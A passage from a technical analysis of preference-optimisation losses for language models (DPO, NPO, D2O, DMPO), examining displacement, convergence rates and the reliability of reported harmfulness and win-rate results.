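| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 50.5 |
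| Followed by DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Followed by the bilevel method | 49.3 | 54.4 |

DPO lowered the Qwen model's score by almost nine points and the Llama model's by less than one. The bilevel method improved both scores, but it kept training on supervised data during the preference stage, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training on correct solutions.

The loss includes a penalty for pairs whose rejected response has the longer gradient. Jian and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep rejected responses from becoming more likely, but the condition they derive for this has the opposite sign. As written, the penalty works against displacement, because a preferred response cannot become less likely when it has the longer gradient.

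### Training on rejected responses alone

D2O addresses a harder problem than DPO because it has no human-preferred responses. The simplest approach is gradient ascent on the loss that pretraining minimises, which lowers the log-probability of each rejected response at a constant rate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective has no minimum at which training would stop.

The objective also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each with its own adjustable score, and training pushes only against the third. A gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second response becomes less likely too, although nobody rejected it, because the step raises each remaining score in proportion to its current probability. Repeated steps concentrate the output on the response that was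 already most likely. In a real network, this also harms the output for other prompts because they share the same weights.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for making models forget selected data, weakens the push as it takes effect. Up to a constant factor, its loss is DPO's with the preferred term deleted, the loss that D2O reduces to without anchors:

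L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]^β ) ].

NPO's gradient is that of plain gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(βu), where u is the response's log-ratio. This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks roughly as exp(βu) once u is far below zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that NPO therefore diverges much more slowly than gradient ascent.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difference. Assume that a push of full weight lowers the log-probability by 1 per unit of training. Gradient ascent then needs L units to lower it by L, while NPO needs

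½ · [ L + ( exp(βL) − 1 ) / β ].

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent, units | NPO at β = 0.1, units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 |
| 100 | 100 | 110,000 |

In a run of ordinary length, NPO may never reach the region where the model breaks down. The probability still falls without limit, but logarithmically rather than linearly in training time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied where such training leads. They checked whether the updates at earlier checkpoints made the final model's answers to held-out prompts more likely. For NPO on two small Llama models, the updates did so at every checkpoint over 70 steps. The lost probability therefore moved in a consistent direction, although no loss term specified a target. This does not show that the final answers were good,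 since a model that steadily approached gibberish would pass the same test.

Wang and colleagues separated DPO's gradient into the push for preferred responses and the push against rejected ones. On prompts like those in training, the push for preferred responses accounted for the movement towards the final answers. On a different set of prompts, the push for preferred responses accounted for this movement early in training, and the push against rejected ones accounted for it later. Removing either the push against rejected responses early or the push for preferred ones late lowered the win rate.

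Pushing against rejected responses can thus help as well as cause damage. Wang and colleagues' variant of DPO gradually shifts weight from preferred to rejected responses, and achieved higher win rates than standard DPO. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' advice, because the shift lowers the ratio d_w / d_l just when displacement is a danger. However, the two teams measured different things, and an answer can win a comparison even if the preferred responses in the training data have become less likely.

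### What the anchors add

D2O's anchors give the lost probability somewhere to go. Their effect depends on where they come from, and the average log-ratio that enters the margin shows how. For a large number of anchors from a distribution ρ,

average log-ratio = KL(ρ ‖ π_ref) − KL(ρ ‖ π).

The second term pulls the policy towards ρ, as described earlier. Fresh samples from the current policy have an expected gradient of zero, so using them removes this pull and the protection against collapse, even though the loss formula is the same. With anchors from the fixed reference, the average starts at zero and becomes negative after any change in the policy, so the term pulls the policy back towards the reference. Most of D2O's anchors come from the reference under added instructions. With these, the average increases as the policy approaches the instructed model and peaks at KL(ρ ‖ π_ref) when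 the two match.

The pull also determines where the lost probability goes, at least for a policy that can represent any distribution. With α = β, D2O drives the rejected response's probability towards zero and divides the rest among the other responses in proportion to ρ. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, rejecting A with anchors from the reference moves the probabilities towards 0, 0.6 and 0.4. B and C keep their relative odds, whereas a loss on A alone would be the same for any split between them.

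That is a real advantage over training on rejected responses alone, but it does not set a floor. The loss depends on the anchors and the rejected response only through a difference. With α = β = 0.1, compare two policies:

| Average anchor log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | D2O loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| −20 | −60 | 4 | 0.018 |

The second policy has made a typical anchor almost 500 million times less likely, yet its loss is much lower. The pull towards the anchors is also weaker, because the shared weight σ(−z) has dropped from 0.27 to 0.018. D2O can therefore displace its anchors, just as DPO can displace its preferred responses.

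Averaging can even make that easier. Suppose all gradients for a prompt have length 1, any two anchors have a cosine of c, and each anchor has a cosine of q with the rejected response. A small step with α = β changes each anchor's log-probability in proportion to

c + (1 − c) / K − q.

With one anchor this is 1 − q, which cannot be negative. With eleven anchors and c = 0.3, it is negative when q exceeds 0.36, because each anchor gets an eleventh of the upward push while the rejected response still gets the full downward push. When there are many anchors, they become less likely if they resemble the rejected response more than they resemble one another. A refusal and a harmful answer probably differ enough to avoid this, but two harmful answers may not.

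Cho and colleagues' mixture would also give D2O a floor. If λR + 1 − λ replaced the rejected response's ratio R in D2O's margin, with α = β and λ = 0.5, a prompt's loss could be below its starting value only while the anchors' average log-ratio was above −0.69. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Did D2O's anchors prevent a collapse?

Duan and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

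| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness (lower is better) | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | 38.63 |
| Supervised training on generated responses | −1.44 | 27.03 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | 38.61 |
| DPO on D2O's responses | −2.97 | 38.64 |
| D2O | −4.27 | 38.66 |

The paper reports that gradient ascent caused catastrophic unlearning, but the MMLU results don't show this. The model's harmfulness also barely changed, and its helpfulness score went from −11.86 to −12.01, so the run seems to have had very little effect. It may have used too small a learning rate or stopped too early to show what unlimited gradient ascent does.

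DPO did not reduce the MMLU score on either dataset, so there was no collapse of this kind for D2O's distributional loss to prevent. The largest drop came from supervised training on responses like D2O's anchors, without any rejected ones, which suggests that imitating the anchors can do damage. D2O may have avoided this damage because its pull towards the anchors weakens as the margin grows, but DPO trained on the same responses avoided it too.

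Removing the anchors did make D2O's answers more harmful and slightly less helpful. On Phi-3-mini, adding responses that the model had corrected itself and GPT-4o had checked as anchors raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed (−15.13 before, −15.35 after). One would expect this if the anchors mainly determine what the policy imitates. None of these scores measures displacement, because that would require tracking the anchors' log-probabilities during training.

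### When averaging hides the hard cases

Recommendation systems are a direct test of averaging, because they have many rejected items for each accepted one. A model reads a user's history and picks the next item from a list. Direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO) trains it with a loss that mirrors D2O's, comparing the implicit reward of one accepted item with the average implicit reward of k rejected items inside a single −log σ.

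Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that adding rejected items eventually made DMPO less accurate while its training loss kept falling. On LastFM, a music-listening dataset, a model based on Llama-2-7B picked the right item in 62.2% of cases with one rejected item per example, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with fifteen. They call this preference optimisation collapse. The models lost accuracy on the trained task but still followed the answer format in more than 95% of cases, so their output had not become incoherent.

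Their explanation is that most rejected items are already easy to tell from the accepted one and dominate the average. During DMPO training, the share of rejected items to which the model assigned at least as high a probability as the accepted one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, even as the loss fell.

The shared weight makes this worse. Suppose an accepted item leads fourteen rejected items by 6 and trails a fifteenth by 2. The average margin is 5.5, so the averaged loss is only 0.004 and every item gets a weight of 0.004. If DPO treated the same items as fifteen separate pairs, the fifteenth would get a weight of 0.88, which is 96% of the total weight.

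Two comparisons support this explanation. According to Hu and colleagues, Softmax DPO, another loss for several rejected items, is less affected by items that the model already separates well. Its accuracy rose from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with nineteen. When they kept DMPO's averaging but trained only on the three most likely of the fifteen rejected items, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. Their full method, DynamicPO, reached 66.6% by also choosing how many hard items to keep and adjusting β for each example. Averaging therefore works acceptably among items of similar difficulty but badly when easy items outnumber hard ones.

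The size of the decline on LastFM is uncertain. The dataset has 1,220 sequences, so if a tenth were used for testing, five percentage points would be about six sequences. But results with a third loss, MPPO, also fell, from 69.2% with five rejected items to 66.5% with nineteen, and selecting hard items also improved DMPO on datasets of books and video games.

D2O averages on the other side of the margin, over anchors instead of rejected responses. It uses a β of 0.1 where Hu and colleagues used 1, which keeps the weights closer together, but the same thing can still happen. If ten anchors have become more likely and the eleventh has become very unlikely, the average may still be high, and the eleventh gets no more weight than the others. Neglecting that anchor is right if it is a harmful answer that slipped through, but not if it is the only one that answers the question properly, because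 the model then loses its most important example.

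## Convergence speed: theory and measurements

The remaining claim about D2O is that it converges faster than DPO. "Convergence" can refer to two different rates, and a theorem about one implies nothing about the other. The *statistical rate* is how quickly the best policy for a sample of labels approaches the best policy for unlimited labels as the sample grows. The *optimisation rate* is how quickly training approaches the minimum on a fixed dataset as the number of steps grows.

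### Error against data

Suppose 73% of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, so the correct margin is 1. If n annotators label this pair, the margin that minimises DPO's loss has a standard error of about 1/√(n · 0.73 · 0.27), which is 0.23 for 100 labels and 0.11 for 400. Further training on the same 100 labels brings the policy closer to the loss-minimising margin but does not reduce that margin's standard error.

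Melnyk and colleagues prove that AOT's remaining violation of dominance shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Xu and colleagues' bound for DPO has the same exponent but applies to a different error. Both results describe the policy that minimises the loss on the sample, not the number of steps needed to find it, so AOT's rate is not evidence that AOT trains faster than DPO.

### Error against steps

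In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) derive optimisation rates for DPO itself. They keep the instance-level loss and vary the *sampler*, the rule that decides which responses to compare.

Their assumptions are strong. There are N possible responses, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Every step uses the exact gradient, which averages over all the pairs the sampler could draw and all the labels annotators could give them. The learning rate is 1/(β²N). The quantity that should reach zero is the error in the margin,

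δ = r(y) − r(y′) − z, where z is the current margin between y and y′.

With a uniform sampler, which compares all pairs equally often, no error exceeds 0.588^T after T steps, so every error is below 0.001 by step 14. This is *linear* convergence, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed share of the error. The mixed samplers that Shi and colleagues propose converge *quadratically*, meaning that the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. Once the error is small, the number of correct decimal places about doubles with each step.

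The definitions of the samplers explain the difference. DPO's gradient contains the error in the preference probability, σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(z), which is approximately δ times the slope of σ. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.20 at a margin of 1, so pairs with very different rewards learn more slowly. A mixed sampler uses two sampling rules together. One draws both responses uniformly. The other draws one response with probability proportional to exp(reward) and its opponent with probability proportional to exp(−reward). Together with the scaling factors in the update, these give a pair with reward difference d a weight of

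2 + exp(d) + exp(−d) = 1 / ( σ(d) · σ(−d) ).

This is exactly the reciprocal of the slope, so it cancels the slope and leaves δ plus a remainder of order δ². Newton's method gains its speed similarly, by dividing the gradient by the curvature.

Nobody knows the true rewards, so the practical version uses the policy's current implicit rewards instead. For two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the error then changes as follows.

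| Step | Uniform sampler | Mixed sampler with implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

With two responses there is only one pair to compare, so the mixed sampler just changes the step size, which a well-chosen learning rate would also do for the uniform sampler. When there are three responses, the pairs have different slopes and no single learning rate suits them all. Shi and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for three responses, with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. In this case, uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly near the optimum at any learning rate up to twice the one they recommend.

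Convergence speed also depends on the limit on the rewards. For two responses whose rewards differ by d, each step under uniform sampling leaves a fraction 1 − 4 · σ(d) · σ(−d) of the error near the optimum. This fraction is 21% when d = 1 and 93% when d = 4, a difference at which 98% of annotators prefer the same response.

Exact gradients are even further from practice, because one exact step for responses of two hundred tokens would have to compare more pairs than any computer could enumerate. When Shi and colleagues add noise to the gradient, their guarantee for the mixed samplers weakens to linear convergence, and only until the error reaches a level set by the size of the noise. In a real run, the statistical error of 0.23 from the earlier example would also far exceed the difference between 0.015 and 0.0013 after two steps.

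Shi and colleagues also built a sampler for language models. They report that, for the same computation budget, it improved on ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF dataset and 5.4% on the Iterative-Prompt dataset. These gains came from changing which responses DPO compares, without changing its loss.

That may explain D2O's speed. Its anchors are the model's more careful answers and its rejected responses are ones people flagged as harmful, so D2O, like the second rule in the mixed sampler, compares responses far apart in reward. However, the theorems don't apply to D2O, because they require labels that favour the worse response as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and D2O always labels the anchor as better.

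### When the labels never disagree

With one-sided labels the margin has no finite target, so the error δ is undefined and the question becomes how fast the loss approaches zero. Consider one pair, and assume that a push of full weight raises its margin by 1 per unit of training time t. The weight is σ(−z), and the margin then satisfies

z + exp(z) = 1 + t.

For large t the loss is close to 1/t.

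| Training time | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 |

Every tenfold reduction in the loss takes ten times as much training, which is slower than linear convergence. This holds for both D2O and DPO with one label per pair, as long as the policy is flexible enough to fit every label. In both cases the loss keeps falling without ever reaching a minimum, so "faster convergence" has to mean that some other quantity, such as a harmfulness score, settles sooner.

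### What D2O achieved

Duan and colleagues tested the trained versions of Alpaca-7B on 1,582 new prompts. For the main DPO baseline, they randomly drew one human-labelled pair per training prompt, and D2O used the same rejected responses. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca and instructed it to put harmlessness first.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate, % |
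|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| DPO, one human-labelled pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43 |
| DPO, all 297,394 human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20 |
| DPO, generated pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.45 |
| DPO, D2O's responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 |

Moving from DPO on human pairs to D2O changes both the data and the loss, and the fifth row separates their effects. Switching to D2O's responses lowered harmfulness by 1.95 and raised the win rate by 20.0 points. Switching to D2O's loss then lowered harmfulness by a further 1.30 and raised the win rate by a further 9.4 points. The data therefore account for about 60% of the drop in harmfulness and 68% of the rise in win rate.

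The model that scored harmfulness was trained on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, the same kind of label that marks D2O's rejected responses, so the main measure favours any method that fits those labels well. Of two reward models trained on other data, one ranks D2O first and the other gives it 2.24, slightly below DPO trained on all human pairs (2.25) and DPO trained on the pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 (2.28). In a blind test on 200 prompts, two students rated D2O's answers as the most harmless and about as helpful as those from DPO trained on the full dataset.

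Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (1.5 billion). They report results for supervised fine-tuning on generated answers alone, among others.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | −14.93 | −4.02 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | DPO, human-labelled pairs | −14.64 | −5.10 | 4.36 |
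| Phi-3-mini | Supervised, generated answers | −15.50 | −0.80 | 6.51 |
| Phi-3-mini | D2O | −15.13 | −2.16 | 4.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 5.61 | −1.18 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | DPO, human-labelled pairs | 4.30 | −1.70 | 15.32 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Supervised, generated answers | −0.71 | −2.50 | 31.98 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | D2O | −3.81 | −1.47 | 38.27 |

On Phi-3-mini, D2O barely changed harmfulness, and supervised fine-tuning beat it on all three measures. Duan and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the DPO training Microsoft had already given the model before release. They add that D2O still surpasses the other DPO variants, but SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, has a higher win rate (6.83%).

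On Qwen2, D2O clearly did best, lowering harmfulness by 9.4 points. But imitating generated answers alone lowered it by 6.3 points, while DPO on human pairs lowered it by 1.3. The comparison does not include DPO on D2O's responses for either model, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

### What the ablations isolate

The ablations on Alpaca-7B change one ingredient of D2O at a time.

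| Version of D2O | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 |
| No new anchors during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80 |
| New anchors every 32 steps | −4.20 | −13.36 | 59.68 |
| Pair-averaged loss | −3.39 | −13.39 | 58.72 |
| No anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32 |
| Anchors without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81 |

Drawing fresh samples during training made almost no difference to D2O, although Duan and colleagues had expected it to help more. D2O works just as well offline with a fixed dataset, so its convergence speed cannot come from following the current policy.

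Without anchors, the harmfulness score was −0.91, almost the same as the −1.02 for DPO trained on human-labelled pairs. By this measure, the human-preferred responses contributed almost nothing, which supports Duan and colleagues' criticism of them.

Anchors without moral instructions did worse than no anchors, as expected if they pull the policy back towards the original model. Anchors speed up the reduction in harmfulness only if they come from a source less harmful than the original model.

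The pair-averaged version is the best test of D2O's loss. It uses the same anchors and rejected responses as D2O but averages after applying −log σ, as DPO would. It lowered harmfulness by 4.75 points, 84% of D2O's 5.63-point reduction. If the figures are right, averaging before −log σ, as D2O does, accounts for at most the remaining 0.88 points, plus 3.1 points of win rate.

There is reason to doubt the three reward-model scores for this version, −3.39, −13.39 and −1.40, because they also appear in another table as the results of D2O with moving reference policies. Two different training runs are unlikely to agree to the second decimal on three measures, so one row is probably a copying error. Both the first version of the paper by Duan and colleagues and the published version contain the repetition.

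The wrong row is more likely to be the one for moving references. Duan and colleagues write that moving the references makes answers more helpful, yet −13.39 is less helpful than the full method's −13.17. Their description of the pair-averaged version, which says that it was worse than D2O on every measure, does fit its row. (The published tables contain at least one other suspicious entry. IPO's MMLU score on Qwen2 is 38.53%, exactly its score on Alpaca, while every other method on Qwen2 scores between 50% and 52%.)

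The moving-reference runs also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Every 100 steps, a reference policy shifts towards the current policy, keeping 99.2% of its old value if the setting has its usual meaning. Over 438 steps, four updates move the reference at most about 3% of the way to the current policy. Such a small change should have little effect, but when Duan and colleagues moved only one of the two references, harmfulness was −3.90 instead of −4.27. If most of that difference is chance, the 0.88-point gap between D2O and its pair-averaged version is only a little over twice the size of the chance variation. The tables give one score per setting and no error bars.

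The coefficients matter more than the order of averaging. With α fixed at 0.1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced D2O's harmfulness from −4.27 to −6.22, although one of the general reward models scored the result lower. With both coefficients at 0.15, harmfulness was −2.25. For DPO on human pairs, it was 0.50 at β = 0.5, 0.06 at β = 0.3 and −1.02 at β = 0.1. The last of these was the smallest β that Duan and colleagues tried for DPO, so a smaller value might have reduced harmfulness further.

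β also affects speed. With optimisers such as Adam, it has little influence on the size of the first steps. But a smaller β keeps the margins small for longer, and the weight σ(−z) near one half, so training continues at full strength until the policy has moved further.

### Reading the loss curves

The direct evidence for faster and more stable convergence is two plots of training loss. Duan and colleagues observe that D2O's loss falls faster and varies less than DPO's, and they attribute the difference to wrong labels.

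It is unclear which DPO run the plot shows. According to the text, it is the run trained on one pair per prompt, but according to the caption, it is the run trained on the full dataset. At a batch size of 32, one epoch takes 438 steps with one pair per prompt and about 9,300 with the full dataset. The full dataset also has many pairs per prompt, which can contradict one another.

Even with the right baseline, the curves would be hard to compare because they show different functions. Suppose a policy trains on two pairs whose gradients do not interfere, and the first pair's margin responds nine times as strongly as the second's. A full-weight push would raise the second margin by 1 per unit of training. The table shows the state after 10 units.

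| Quantity | Trained with DPO | Trained with the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 4.46 and 2.18 | 6.94 and 0.77 |
| Training loss on the plot | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| DPO loss of the resulting policy | 0.059 | 0.191 |

The policy trained with DPO has the lower DPO loss, because averaging lets the easy pair reduce the weight on the hard one. On a plot, however, the averaged loss would appear to converge almost three times as well. The same effect may explain part of the difference in the plots. Comparing the two methods requires evaluating both policies with the same function on the same held-out responses.

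Averaging also smooths the curve directly. If the log-ratios of anchors and rejected responses are independent and have equal variance, averaging over eleven anchors reduces the standard deviation of a prompt's margin by 26%, regardless of what the policy has learned.

The level of the loss has a stronger effect on how smooth the curve looks. A small fluctuation in the margin changes the loss in proportion to the slope of −log σ, which has a magnitude of 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the same fluctuation changes the loss about fifteen times less at the larger margin. Any method whose pairs are easy to tell apart will therefore soon have a low, smooth loss curve. D2O's pairs should be easy to tell apart, since its anchors share a cautious style that the rejected responses lack.

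Human-labelled pairs are harder to predict. Even the harmfulness model ordered only 70% of test pairs correctly. If it had the same confidence in every pair, the lowest average loss it could reach on new pairs would be about 0.61, close to the starting value of 0.69. A policy with the same accuracy would have a high, jagged loss curve in its first epoch, however well its optimiser worked.

### Steps, responses and compute

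Harmfulness scores during training are better evidence because they apply the same measure to both methods. Duan and colleagues report that, in the first quarter of training, D2O lowered harmfulness by 4.9 points, five times as much as DPO trained on one pair per prompt. This was 87% of D2O's total reduction.

How significant this result is depends on what "a quarter of training" means. D2O ran for one epoch and DPO for three, but each D2O step processes twelve responses per prompt, while each DPO step processes two.

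| Amount of training | Steps | Responses processed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, whole run | 1,314 | 84,096 |
| D2O, whole run | 438 | 168,192 |
| DPO, first quarter of its run | about 329 | 21,024 |
| D2O, first quarter of its run | about 110 | 42,048 |

If each quarter is a quarter of that method's own run, D2O achieved five times the reduction with a third of the steps and twice the responses, making it about fifteen times as fast per step and 2.5 times as fast per response. If the comparison is at an equal number of steps, D2O achieved five times the reduction but processed six times as many responses, so DPO was slightly faster per response. D2O is faster per step in both cases, but it is unclear whether it is faster per unit of compute.

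Neither count includes generation. Before training, the original model had to generate the initial anchors, each up to 512 tokens long. Generation is slower than computing the probability of existing text because it produces one token at a time. However, the initial anchors only have to be generated once and can be reused in several training runs. Duan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that D2O converges in fewer steps but needs more computation for its samples and more processors to fit them into a batch.

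The reported training times do not settle the question of convergence speed. Duan and colleagues report four hours for DPO on the full dataset and about an hour and a half for each of the other experiments, on eight A100 processors. The full dataset has 21 times as many pairs as the small one, so training on it at the same speed and for the same number of epochs should have taken about 32 hours. Either that run was shorter than the stated three epochs or much of the reported time was spent on something other than processing responses.

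All the preference methods also shared one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which comes from an earlier recipe for DPO. A higher rate might have brought DPO to the same score in fewer steps, or made it unstable. Comparing their speed would require tuning the rate separately for each loss.

The pair-averaged version avoids most of these problems because, on the same schedule, it processes the same responses as D2O in the same number of steps. Only its final score is available, but D2O trained for a single epoch, so a much slower loss should have finished well behind. The pair-averaged version finished 0.88 points behind D2O in harmfulness, while DPO on human-labelled pairs, with three times as many steps, finished 3.25 points behind.
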